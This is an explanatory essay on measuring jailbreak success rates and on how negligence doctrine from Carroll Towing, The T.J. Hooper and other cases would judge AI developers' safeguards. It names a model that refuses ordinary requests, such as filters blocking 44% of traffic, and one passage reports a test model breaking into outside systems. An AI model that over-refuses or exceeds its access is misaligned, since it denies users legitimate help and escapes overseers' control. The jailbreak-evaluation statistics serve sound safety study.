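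Even good graders can overstate a jailbreak rate when real successes are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels on two sets of responses. On the set that included refusals, the best grader wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. Suppose 1% of attacks on a system really succeed and this grader catches 90% of them. The measured rate will be 6.6%, with 0.9 percentage points from real successes and 5.7 from mistakes, so about six in seven of the reported successes will be false. The grader's error rate would probably be lower on a system that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. Still, automated grading alone cannot show whether attacks on a very robust system succeed 1% or 5% of the time, so a person has to read the answers.

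A grader can make different kinds of errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because its errors differ between the two, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A lawyer who cited a gap like that to argue that a developer's model was safer than a competitor's would be relying entirely on grading errors.

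Souly and colleagues suggested that lenient graders exaggerated so much because the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the model's answers worse, as also happened with the attacks on Anthropic's filters. But the UK AI Security Institute later found that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. These findings count against a developer's argument that jailbroken answers are mostly useless.

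### Repeated tries

A 1% chance of success per try grows to about 63% over 100 independent tries, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Researchers have published misleading comparisons because they overlooked differences in the number of answers each method was allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but allowed its own method 392 answers per request and the rival only one. If each of 392 independent answers has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

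Picking the best of several different attacks has a similar effect. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models with ordinary refusal training, and the most effective one scored 0.74 out of 1 on each model. Taking the best of the 37 results for each prompt raised the scores to between 0.95 and 0.99. An attacker needs only one method to work, so the higher scores better indicate what a determined person could have obtained.

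Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating a request. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open-weight model, without a jailbreak. It gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, the grader, using StrongREJECT's instructions, found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. One researcher who read the answers informally put the figure at about 42%, and phrase matching gave 100%. The same model's rate on the same requests therefore ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the number of tries and the grader. Llama 2 had no filters around it in this test, so these figures should not be applied to current commercial systems.

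The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent. The table shows how much that assumption can matter for someone who plans to make the same request 100 times. In each row, the average chance of success per try starts at 1%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on every try | 63% |
| Half of requests have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
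| One request in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% |
| Every request has a 1% chance, but the developer blocks the account after 20 tries | 18% |

When some requests are easier than others, the simple formula always overstates the average chance of success. After one success, later tries are far from independent because the attacker can reuse the same method.

The expected number of successes across all users is simpler to calculate because it doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. A million attempts with an average success rate of 1% produce about 10,000 successes on average. The average rate is the relevant figure for the total harm that a safeguard lets through. In a suit about one persistent user, the chance that at least one of that user's attempts succeeds is more relevant, and it can be very different from the average rate.

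### What zero successes can prove

A developer may report that none of its test attacks succeeded. This result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but does not show that the rate is zero.

Suppose 10,000 independent trials produce no successes. If the true chance of success per trial is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. To find the upper bound at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

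(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If the true jailbreak rate were above 0.03%, a tester running 10,000 trials would have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That threshold is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. By the same rule, a developer would need about three million trials without a success to support a claim that fewer than one attempt in a million gets through.

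An upper bound of 0.03% would still allow 300 successes in a million attempts. The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. If the tester made the 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic requests 100 times each, and the model treated all versions of a request alike, the test would contain only 100 separate trials, and the upper bound would be about 3%.

The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the 10,000 trials as a random sample of the attacks the system will face. But nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks to sample from, and a real attacker has good reason to pick one the tester left out. More trials of the same kind will tighten the bound but won't make it more relevant to new kinds of attack.

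FAR.AI says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the specific attacks it ran, but that this does not certify that either model is safe.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Defenses that scored near-zero failure rates on fixed tests have later failed against adaptive adversaries. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, said that each time developers improved their defenses over the previous two years, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. He expected the attacks to keep getting more complex and thought a solution was still a long way off.

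HarmBench and StrongREJECT are therefore mostly of historical interest as measures of a leading system's safety, although researchers still use their graders. In Mu's comparison, StrongREJECT's grader came second of the six and HarmBench's third. Newer benchmarks can help to compare models on the same questions. Scale AI's *Fortress* examines whether safeguards block helpful answers as well as harmful ones, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces an early version of a shared industry test. But for their most heavily defended topics, developers and governments now rely much more on people and programs that keep changing the attack.

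Fixed tests are still useful to developers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds of testing, and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers to look for undiscovered weaknesses. Rerunning old attacks shows whether a known weakness has returned. If it has, and someone is injured as a result, the developer will struggle to say that it could not have known.

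That search can be very large. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of running one chip for 80 years, to look automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, and said it would continue after release. The figure measures OpenAI's effort rather than the models' robustness, since a developer could run a poor search for just as long. Evidence of effort still has some value in negligence, where the question is how carefully the developer behaved.

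There is no agreed way to judge a safeguard from these tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, the share of harmless prompts their safeguards block, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they are bypassed. It also recommends separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, because the safeguards may differ between them. For example, a business customer who connects directly to the model may not have the same filters as someone using the developer's app. A test of the app would then be poor evidence in a suit about a user of the customer's product.

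## United States v. Carroll Towing and the weighing of cost against risk

Tests can show how often a safeguard fails and how much better another would have done, but not whether a careful developer would have paid for the better one. American lawyers often approach that question through a short passage in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge that sank in New York.

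### The barge and its missing attendant

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Five other barges were tied in a row alongside her, so her lines to the pier held all six. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Before it started, two men from the tug carelessly checked and readjusted the *Anna C*'s lines, and soon afterwards wind and tide carried all six barges down the river. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. She tipped over, dumped her flour and sank.

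Two tugs with pumps had come to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after it, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later. The court concluded that he had made up his explanation for his absence.

The barge's owner, Conners Marine, wanted compensation. The tug's owner and charterer argued that Conners shared the blame because its bargee should have been aboard. The court therefore developed what is probably the best-known test of carelessness in American law to decide whether the injured party had been careless.

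Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, reviewed thirteen earlier decisions on unattended vessels and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the care an owner must take depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L.

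Hand put no number on any of the three factors. He wrote that the danger is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly moving barges. As for the burden of keeping someone aboard, he wrote that the barge must not be "the bargee's prison". In a busy wartime harbor in January, with short days and hurried crews, somebody was quite likely to handle the lines badly. The Second Circuit therefore held that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse for being away, but left open whether he had to be there at night.

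The judges then divided the damage. The bargee could not have prevented the breakaway, because the tug's men would have ignored him, so Conners recovered in full for the collision. But he could have noticed the leak and called for the pumps, so Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

An AI developer's account monitoring resembles a bargee in this respect. It may not stop a user's first successful jailbreak, but it can stop the user from coming back for the rest of the instructions. By the same reasoning, a developer that was careless only in its monitoring would be liable only for the harm that competent monitoring would have prevented.

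Hand also expected the owner to allow for other people's carelessness. A developer has to consider deliberate misuse, and courts are often more reluctant to hold anyone but the wrongdoer responsible for that. Still, misuse of a popular model is at least as predictable as a badly tied rope in a busy harbor.

### One more precaution

Read literally, P × L is the whole expected loss from the danger. Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so courts compare the cost of one more precaution with the additional harm it would have prevented. A developer that has spent $100 million on safeguards can still be negligent for leaving out a $10,000 fix, while one that has spent very little may have done enough if no further precaution was worth the money.

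Applied to a safeguard against jailbreaks, the test finds breach if

B < N × (s₀ − s₁) × u × L

B is now the yearly cost of the precaution. N is the number of serious attempts to get harmful help each year, and s₀ and s₁ are the shares of those attempts that succeed before and after the developer adds the precaution. The uplift, u, is the added chance that a successful attempt leads to harm, and L is the loss if it does.

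Suppose two models each face 1,000 serious jailbreak attempts a year, and a new filter would cut the success rate from 5% to 1%. The first model's users want help with a weapon, while the second model's users want help with something that can cause only minor damage but does so more often.

| | Weapon | Minor damage |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate without and with the filter | 5% and 1% | 5% and 1% |
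| Successes prevented | 40 | 40 |
| Added chance of harm per success (u) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if harm occurs (L) | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Expected loss prevented each year | $4 million | $4,000 |

If the filter costs $1 million a year, leaving it out is careless for the first model and reasonable for the second, even though both have a 5% jailbreak rate.

The same calculation applies to precautions beyond the filter. At a 1% jailbreak rate, ten weapon attempts a year still succeed, and the expected loss is $1 million. A further precaution that halved the rate would prevent $500,000 of that loss. If it cost $2 million, the developer could decline it, and 1% would be a reasonable residual rate for that model in that year. If an engineer later found a way to achieve the same reduction for $100,000, a 1% rate would no longer be reasonable. Under the Hand formula, the acceptable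 jailbreak rate is therefore whatever remains after the developer has taken every precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent.

The expected loss a filter prevents also depends on how heavily the model is used. At 100,000 weapon attempts a year instead of 1,000, the same filter would prevent $400 million of expected loss. The cost of running it would also rise with traffic, but the cost of designing it mostly would not, so a company with many users should generally be able to justify a lower jailbreak rate than a company with few. N and s must also be measured in the same unit. If N is a number of people, s has to be the chance that a person eventually gets through, since a determined person may try hundreds of times.

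Under this definition of uplift, the filter prevents only half as much harm if half of the people it stops can get equally good help from another company's model. Each developer therefore has to do less when its competitors' safeguards are worse, and a whole industry could excuse weak safeguards this way. A developer can fairly argue that the information was in any library, but the argument that people would have gone to a competitor would appeal less to a jury, even when it is true.

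### Over-refusal as part of the burden

B, the burden of precautions, has to include more than computing and staff. Every harmless request that the filter blocks also adds to B, and users bear most of that added burden.

Suppose the first model handles a billion harmless requests a year and each wrongful refusal costs the user an average of 50 cents in time and trouble. A filter that wrongly refused 0.05% of those requests would cost users $250,000. Adding the $1 million running cost brings the total burden to $1.25 million, still less than the $4 million of expected harm prevented. A filter that refused 44% of them, as Anthropic's early prototype did with ordinary traffic, would cost users $220 million and fail the test.

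A plaintiff could object that the developer is counting burdens it does not bear. But Hand did something similar when he counted the bargee's freedom to go ashore, which mattered more to the bargee than to Conners. Ramakrishnan also quotes an influential summary of American tort law under which a risk is weighed against the social utility of the defendant's conduct, which surely includes the benefits to users.

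The average of 50 cents covers very different cases. Most people whom a filter wrongly refuses will rephrase the question or look up the answer elsewhere. But a few will be asking whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a refusal could contribute to an injury. The calculation should include those injuries, which for topics such as medicine and suicide could be large enough to make a stricter filter the more dangerous choice.

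### How far to trust the arithmetic

Developers can measure s₀ and s₁ by testing, though imperfectly. The other numbers are much less certain. A developer can count the attempts it detects but has to guess how many it misses. For mass-casualty weapons, there have been too few real attacks to estimate u from experience. L could be anything from one death to a pandemic.

In the weapon example, suppose that N, u and L could each be ten times too high or too low. If all three are too high, the filter prevents only $4,000 of expected loss a year, the same as in the minor-damage example. If all three are too low, it prevents $4 billion, and two honest experts could easily arrive at estimates this far apart.

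Very large losses also tend to dominate the calculation. If each successful jailbreak in the same example also had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the 40 successes that the filter prevents would account for another $4 million in expected losses, doubling the total. No test could distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in a billion, so half of the total would rest on a guess. Leaving the catastrophe out would be worse, because that amounts to guessing that its probability is zero.

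The formula is still useful when the answer is the same across the whole plausible range. A $3,000 fix is worth making even on the lowest estimate here, and a filter that costs $5 billion a year isn't worth it even on the highest. This helps plaintiffs most where the missing safeguard was cheap, and some of the best-documented safeguards now add only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

Many juries will never hear the formula from the judge. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation. The instruction does not mention probabilities or costs. Lawyers can still argue about both, and expert witnesses can estimate them, but the jurors are deciding whether the company behaved prudently. Hand himself was reviewing a trial judge's findings, and he said only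 that the algebra "possibly" helped to make the idea clearer.

This difference could hurt a developer that weighed the cost of a safeguard against the expected harm and acted on the result. For example, an internal memo might value the expected suicides at $3 million a year, put the cost of the filter at $4 million and recommend against the filter. Jurors who see a dead teenager's parents in the courtroom may well decide that no careful person would write such a memo, even if an economist might approve of it.

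### The cricket ball and the oil spill

British judges approached small risks a little differently in two decisions that courts and scholars elsewhere still discuss. The decisions don't bind American courts, but they deal directly with when a careful person may accept a small danger.

*Bolton v Stone*, which the House of Lords decided in 1951, arose from a cricket match near Manchester in August 1947. A batsman hit a ball over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch, and it traveled almost 100 yards before striking Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. People had played cricket there since about 1864, and the evidence showed that roughly six balls had gone into the road in 38 years.

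Stone argued that a single earlier ball in the road was warning enough. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed and found for the club. Lord Porter reasoned that an injury has to be probable enough that a reasonable person would anticipate it, because nobody could drive a car if foreseeing a possible injury were enough to make them negligent. Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline. He thought a careful person tries not to create a substantial risk and may disregard only an extremely small one.

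Lord Reid did not accept the difficulty of preventing a substantial risk as an excuse for the club. He thought a club should not play on a ground at all if it could not do so without creating such a risk. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a defendant may leave even a substantial risk in place if removing it would cost more than the expected harm.

Fifteen years later he wrote the judgment in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, reported in 1967 and usually called *The Wagon Mound No.2* because it was the second of two cases about the same oil spill. The crew of the *Wagon Mound* had let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour through an open valve. Sparks from welding ignited floating cotton debris soaked in the oil, and the fire destroyed boats and part of a wharf. Furnace oil on water catches fire only in very exceptional circumstances, so the ship's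 operators could say the danger was tiny.

They lost in the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia at the time. It held that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. They had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, and a vigilant engineer could have stopped it by closing the valve.

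Together, Lord Reid's opinions mean that a defendant must remove a substantial risk or stop the activity, may weigh expense against a small risk, and may ignore a far-fetched one. To remove the risk, the cricket club would have had to build a much higher fence or give up the ground. In the ship's case, there was nothing to weigh against the danger. In Hand's terms, P was small in both cases, but B was considerable for the club and less than zero for the ship.

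A rare jailbreak that a developer could block with a simple change looks much more like the open valve, while one it could block only by refusing half of all chemistry questions is closer to the cricket ground. The developer's knowledge also matters, because the Privy Council thought the engineer ought to have known that this kind of oil could burn on water. A developer that has read a report of a working jailbreak is in a worse position than the engineer, who may never have thought about the risk of fire.

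Scale makes it hard for a large developer to rely on *Bolton*. If one conversation in ten million led to a serious injury, a billion conversations a week would produce about 100 serious injuries a week. Lord Reid cared how often a ball might land in the road, which depends on how much cricket the club plays as well as on the odds for any one stroke.

A later English judge took that view of a club whose balls kept landing on its neighbors' property, calling the club negligent every time a ball came over the fence and did damage, because it was certain to happen again. The High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) quotes him in a case about a woman hit in the eye by a cricket ball in a London park. She lost because anyone on the path could see grown men playing cricket and a warning sign would have added nothing to what she could see. But the High Court also rejected the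 idea that *Bolton* always excuses a low probability. A court has to consider the chance of an accident, its possible severity and what the defendant could have done about it. Unlike walkers in a park, people hurt by someone else's use of a chatbot usually cannot see the danger coming.

### Keeping the model back

If no safeguard works well enough, a developer can delay a model, remove a capability or limit who may use it. Under the formula, each of these is a precaution like any other. It reduces the number of successful attempts, perhaps to zero, and B includes all the benefits that people lose as a result.

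For an entire general-purpose model those lost benefits are usually enormous, so the formula will rarely require a developer to withhold it. A narrower restriction is easier to justify. In the weapon example, ten successes a year remained after the developer added the filter. Suppose that giving advanced answers in that field only to verified laboratories would stop nine of them and cost everyone else $300,000 a year in lost help. The restriction would prevent $900,000 of expected loss a year, so omitting it would be careless. A temporary restriction sacrifices even less benefit. Ramakrishnan describes releasing a model first to the organizations that run critical infrastructure, so they can find and fix weaknesses in their software before the public, including any attackers, can use the model.

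In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that a court would consider whether a developer should have released its model at all. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. If somebody jailbroke a model to run an enormous scam, a developer that had done all the usual training and testing would probably escape liability, even if its own engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. Weil thinks the responsible course in such a situation may be to wait until better safeguards exist.

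Ramakrishnan disagrees with this account of the law. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark about the cricket ground. Courts sometimes refuse to second-guess the decision to carry on an activity, but he attributes much of that to social norms. People accept that drivers take unnecessary trips, but they have not accepted that a company may release a dangerous AI system because the harm would be hard to predict or prevent. He had found no developer that tried this defense in court, as they all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

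He is probably right that negligence law can reach the decision to release. But the Pennsylvania test is hard to meet for a model that helps millions of people with their homework, because such a model is plainly not too harmful for anyone to use. A plaintiff will usually do better to attack a specific choice, such as offering a particular capability to anonymous users. In England, plaintiffs face a further obstacle because the Compensation Act 2006 allows a court to consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

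### Who pays for the harm that remains

After the developer adds the filter and reasonably declines the $2 million precaution, ten weapon attempts a year still succeed, with an expected loss of $1 million. Under negligence law, the victims or their insurers bear that loss.

Weil would make developers strictly liable for injuries by classing the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues for this partly on grounds of fairness and partly because of the incentives it creates. The developer knows far more than any judge or regulator about what its model can do and which precautions might work. If it has to pay for every injury, it has a reason to use that knowledge, including to invent safeguards that no plaintiff's lawyer would have thought to ask for. He also argues that strict liability should not hold back worthwhile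 products, because if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the damage and continue.

Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, reaches a similar conclusion in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He would apply the same category, also called ultrahazardous activities, to advanced AI. These activities stay dangerous even when everybody is careful. Developers themselves describe their guardrails as imperfect, so some risk to computer systems will remain whatever they do. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires.

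Porcaro's main example is weaker than his argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into outside computer systems, and the company had taken nearly a week to realize it was responsible. But Porcaro says OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, which sounds like ordinary carelessness that a negligence suit could already address.

Ramakrishnan's main reply concerns benefits that developers do not capture. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $10 million a year to users, but a few users misuse them and cause $2 million in injuries. The developer earns $1 million from the answers. Society gains $8 million overall, but under strict liability the developer loses $1 million and so has an incentive to make the model refuse such questions. Under negligence, giving the answers is reasonable,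 so the developer can keep giving them without being liable for the injuries.

Weil's point that worthwhile products will survive holds only if the developer can charge for most of the value it creates. Software companies often can't, and some of the most useful answers come from free products. Weil has elsewhere suggested subsidies to make up the difference. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because even a heavily subsidized company saves money by refusing any question that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would change that, and a government probably couldn't run one well.

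This reply is convincing for medicine, coding and most of what people use chatbots for. It is much less convincing for detailed help with a biological weapon, where few people have a legitimate need for the answer and one misuse could be catastrophic. A strict rule that covered only the most dangerous capabilities would block little of value. Ramakrishnan considers such a rule but objects that its boundary is hard to draw. The rule would presumably cover attacking a power grid without human help, but he is not sure about finding flaws in sophisticated software, which defenders also need to do.

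He also argues that strict liability works badly for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion in damage and can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns are products of his figures.

| Safety level | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
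| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The Hand formula requires the comprehensive level, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so under strict liability its cheapest choice is the basic level, at $60 million including the expected loss. The advanced level would cost it $75 million and the comprehensive level $205 million.

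On Ramakrishnan's numbers, negligence gives the company an incentive to adopt the advanced level but not the comprehensive one, although he thinks it gives a significant incentive to adopt both. If a court would accept the advanced level as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million on it and escape liability, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic level. If the court would accept only the comprehensive level, escaping liability would require spending $200 million, and the company would do better to stay at the basic level and risk bankruptcy. Negligence gives better incentives here than strict liability, but neither rule would persuade a purely self-interested company to be as careful as it should be.

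Weil recognizes the bankruptcy problem and proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a model causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the injury. This works only if near misses are common enough. With 1,000 for every catastrophe, he calculates, the awards could cover harms up to 1,000 times what the developer can insure against. With only ten, they would probably be too small to influence its choices about the worst risks. For jailbreaks, a court would also need some way to distinguish near misses from incidents that carried little risk of catastrophe, and the amount of the award would depend on u and L, the same poorly known values that make the Hand formula hard to apply.

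American courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI on their own. Porcaro concedes that strict liability has traditionally covered physical danger, not stolen data or money. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have usually applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than sell them, which is why gun makers have avoided it. An influential restatement of tort law also excludes any activity in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities are becoming more common each year. State legislatures could still impose strict liability, and Porcaro thinks they should consider it.

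## The T.J. Hooper and the weight of industry practice

A developer sued over a jailbreak will often be able to show that its safeguards were about as good as its competitors'. Learned Hand addressed that kind of defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another case about lost barges, fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. His opinion is still the leading American authority on how far industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade ordinarily do, can excuse a defendant.

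### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the coast toward New York. At about midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow leaked and sank.

The weather bureau broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast predicted worse weather. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast because their owner had not supplied radio receivers and the masters' own sets were out of order.

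Only one towing line supplied receivers to its tugs. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A receiver was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of some dangers. The Second Circuit held the tugs liable, but only for half the loss of the barges, which were also unfit for the voyage.

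The cargo owners also had unusually good evidence of causation. The tows that heard the forecast had put into harbor, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had heard it. In a jailbreak case, the nearest equivalent is replaying the chat log through a competitor's filter.

Hand did not need his famous sentence about universal disregard to decide the case, because he also found that the trade had no custom about receivers. Some tugs had them and some did not, and he thought the owners who did without were "too slack". In *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992), the law professor Richard Epstein pointed out that the trial judge had found radios almost universal on coastal tugs. Hand reached a different finding because he looked at what the owners supplied rather than what was on board.

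Hand's remark is more sensibly read to mean that one firm's use of a precaution shows that it is possible and worth considering, but the court must still weigh its burden against the risk. A literal reading would let the most cautious firm set the standard for everyone, yet Anthropic's competitors did not become negligent for answering biology questions just because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked.

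The opinion also shows some hindsight. Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable receiver "can now be got at small cost", but the barges had sunk four years earlier. A jury that hears a case in 2030 about an injury in 2026 will need to know what filters could do in 2026 and how much they cost then.

Courts still follow the case. Go Syfert, a case-law database, counts 67 citations in the past 25 years. Under the usual modern rule, following custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. Departing from custom probably hurts a defendant more than following it helps, because a precaution that everyone else managed to take can't have been very difficult.

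Industry custom is better evidence of reasonable care when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, who can switch to a competitor if they think the product is too dangerous. Someone poisoned or stalked by a chatbot's user did not choose the chatbot, so competition gives developers little reason to protect that person. The fact that all developers offer the same protection is therefore weaker evidence that it is enough.

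### Helling v. Carey

The Supreme Court of Washington took Hand's principle further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two eye doctors since 1959, and from 1963 she complained of irritation, which they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them tested her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had glaucoma for at least ten years.

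Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. About 1 in 25,000 people under 40 had it, compared with 2 or 3 percent of people over 40. A jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed because the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and the damage to Helling's sight was permanent. It held the doctors negligent as a matter of law and left only the amount of damages for a new trial.

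One in 25,000 is 0.004%, so a developer can't assume that a court will accept a failure rate just because it is small. But the figure describes how rare the disease was, which is closer to the chance that a given user will come to harm than to a jailbreak rate.

Justice Hunter's opinion also included no arithmetic. Suppose the test cost $5. Finding one case among 25,000 young patients would cost $125,000. If 2% of the healthy patients had a high reading, the doctors would have to send about 500 people for further tests to find the one who was ill. Saving a young woman's sight may well be worth that, but that is less obvious than the court made it sound. A filter that checks every request has the same problem. Each check costs almost nothing, but if real attacks are very rare, most of the requests it flags will be harmless.

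Three justices agreed with the result but were uncomfortable with the reasoning. Justice Utter, who wrote for them, thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, and he would have said so openly.

The Washington legislature tried to undo the decision in 1975 with a statute requiring a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning that others in the profession possessed. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the same court held that the rule had survived, partly because legislators had removed a reference to the care doctors actually practiced. By *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the court had settled on the standard of a reasonably prudent practitioner, with the profession's usual practice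 as evidence.

Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling* in finding a whole specialty negligent without an expert who would say so. Many states have continued to let doctors' customs define the standard of care in malpractice cases, although Philip Peters, in *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom* (2000), counted a dozen that had expressly stopped. *Helling* is therefore weak support for a judge who wants to find every AI developer negligent without hearing from engineers. But courts' reluctance to follow *Helling* mostly concerned doctors, and it left *The T.J. Hooper* intact for ordinary businesses.

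So it matters whether AI developers count as professionals. Ramakrishnan notes that Choi and another law professor, Chinmayi Sharma, have suggested a professional standard of care for them, modeled on medical malpractice. If courts adopted it and deferred to custom, as they often do with doctors, a developer with industry-standard safeguards would be much less likely to be found negligent. Courts seem unlikely to do this soon, because AI engineers have no licensing body or agreed standards of practice.

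### State of the art and reasonable alternative designs

The state of the art is the best that is technically and economically feasible at the time, whether or not firms commonly do it. In Hand's account of the tugs, radio receivers were state of the art in 1928 but not customary. The gap between state of the art and custom can be large in AI, because a lab may publish a better filter months or years before most companies use one.

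The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, notes that "state of the art" is used inconsistently to mean industry custom, the safest technology in commercial use, or the cutting edge of scientific knowledge. A developer could easily meet the standard of industry custom but could almost never meet that of cutting-edge science.

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a product's design is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and failing to do so made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement is not itself law, but many states have a similar rule. A Texas statute requires the plaintiff to show a safer alternative that was economically and technologically feasible. California's rule favors plaintiffs more. Once a plaintiff shows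 that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

In a jailbreak case, the alternative design would usually be the same model with a better safeguard. The plaintiff would have to show that the safeguard was available when the developer supplied the model, that it would have reduced the risk, and that its cost and side effects were acceptable. Under the Restatement's commentary, an alternative is inadequate if it introduces other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. A developer could use this to argue against a proposed suicide filter that would cut off people asking for help.

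Expert testimony that a design was practical can be enough, even if the plaintiff has no prototype and no manufacturer had ever considered the design. But a competitor's working safeguard is better evidence than an expert's prediction. If one developer runs a filter on millions of conversations for about 1% more computing, as Anthropic reports, other developers will struggle to argue that such filters are impossible or ruinously expensive.

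The other developer could still explain why the comparison is unfair. Anthropic's least compute-intensive check reads signals inside Claude, so the other developer would have to train its own version on its own model and might get worse results. A company with 30 employees could not match the staff behind Anthropic's filter. That filter covers weapons, so it is little evidence of whether a filter for stalking would work. These are good objections to a claim that the developer should have achieved the same jailbreak rate, but weaker ones to a claim that it should have had some filter.

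Anthropic published its 1% figure in January 2026, so the figure is poor evidence of what a competitor should have known in 2024. Each such publication raises the standard for other companies from then on, because they no longer have to work out the method themselves. It may also raise the standard for the company that published it, which could make its lawyers more reluctant to approve publication.

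All this is product liability law, which may not apply to AI software. But plaintiffs can use the same evidence in negligence cases, because they normally have to say what a careful developer would have done.

### What developers ordinarily do in late 2026

Custom among the largest American developers is easier to describe than it was two years ago, at least for weapons and cyberattacks. The table gives examples of each practice and does not list every company that follows it.

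| Practice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI |
| Filters on biological or cyber topics | Anthropic (Claude Fable), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol), xAI (biological and chemical weapons, from Grok 4) |
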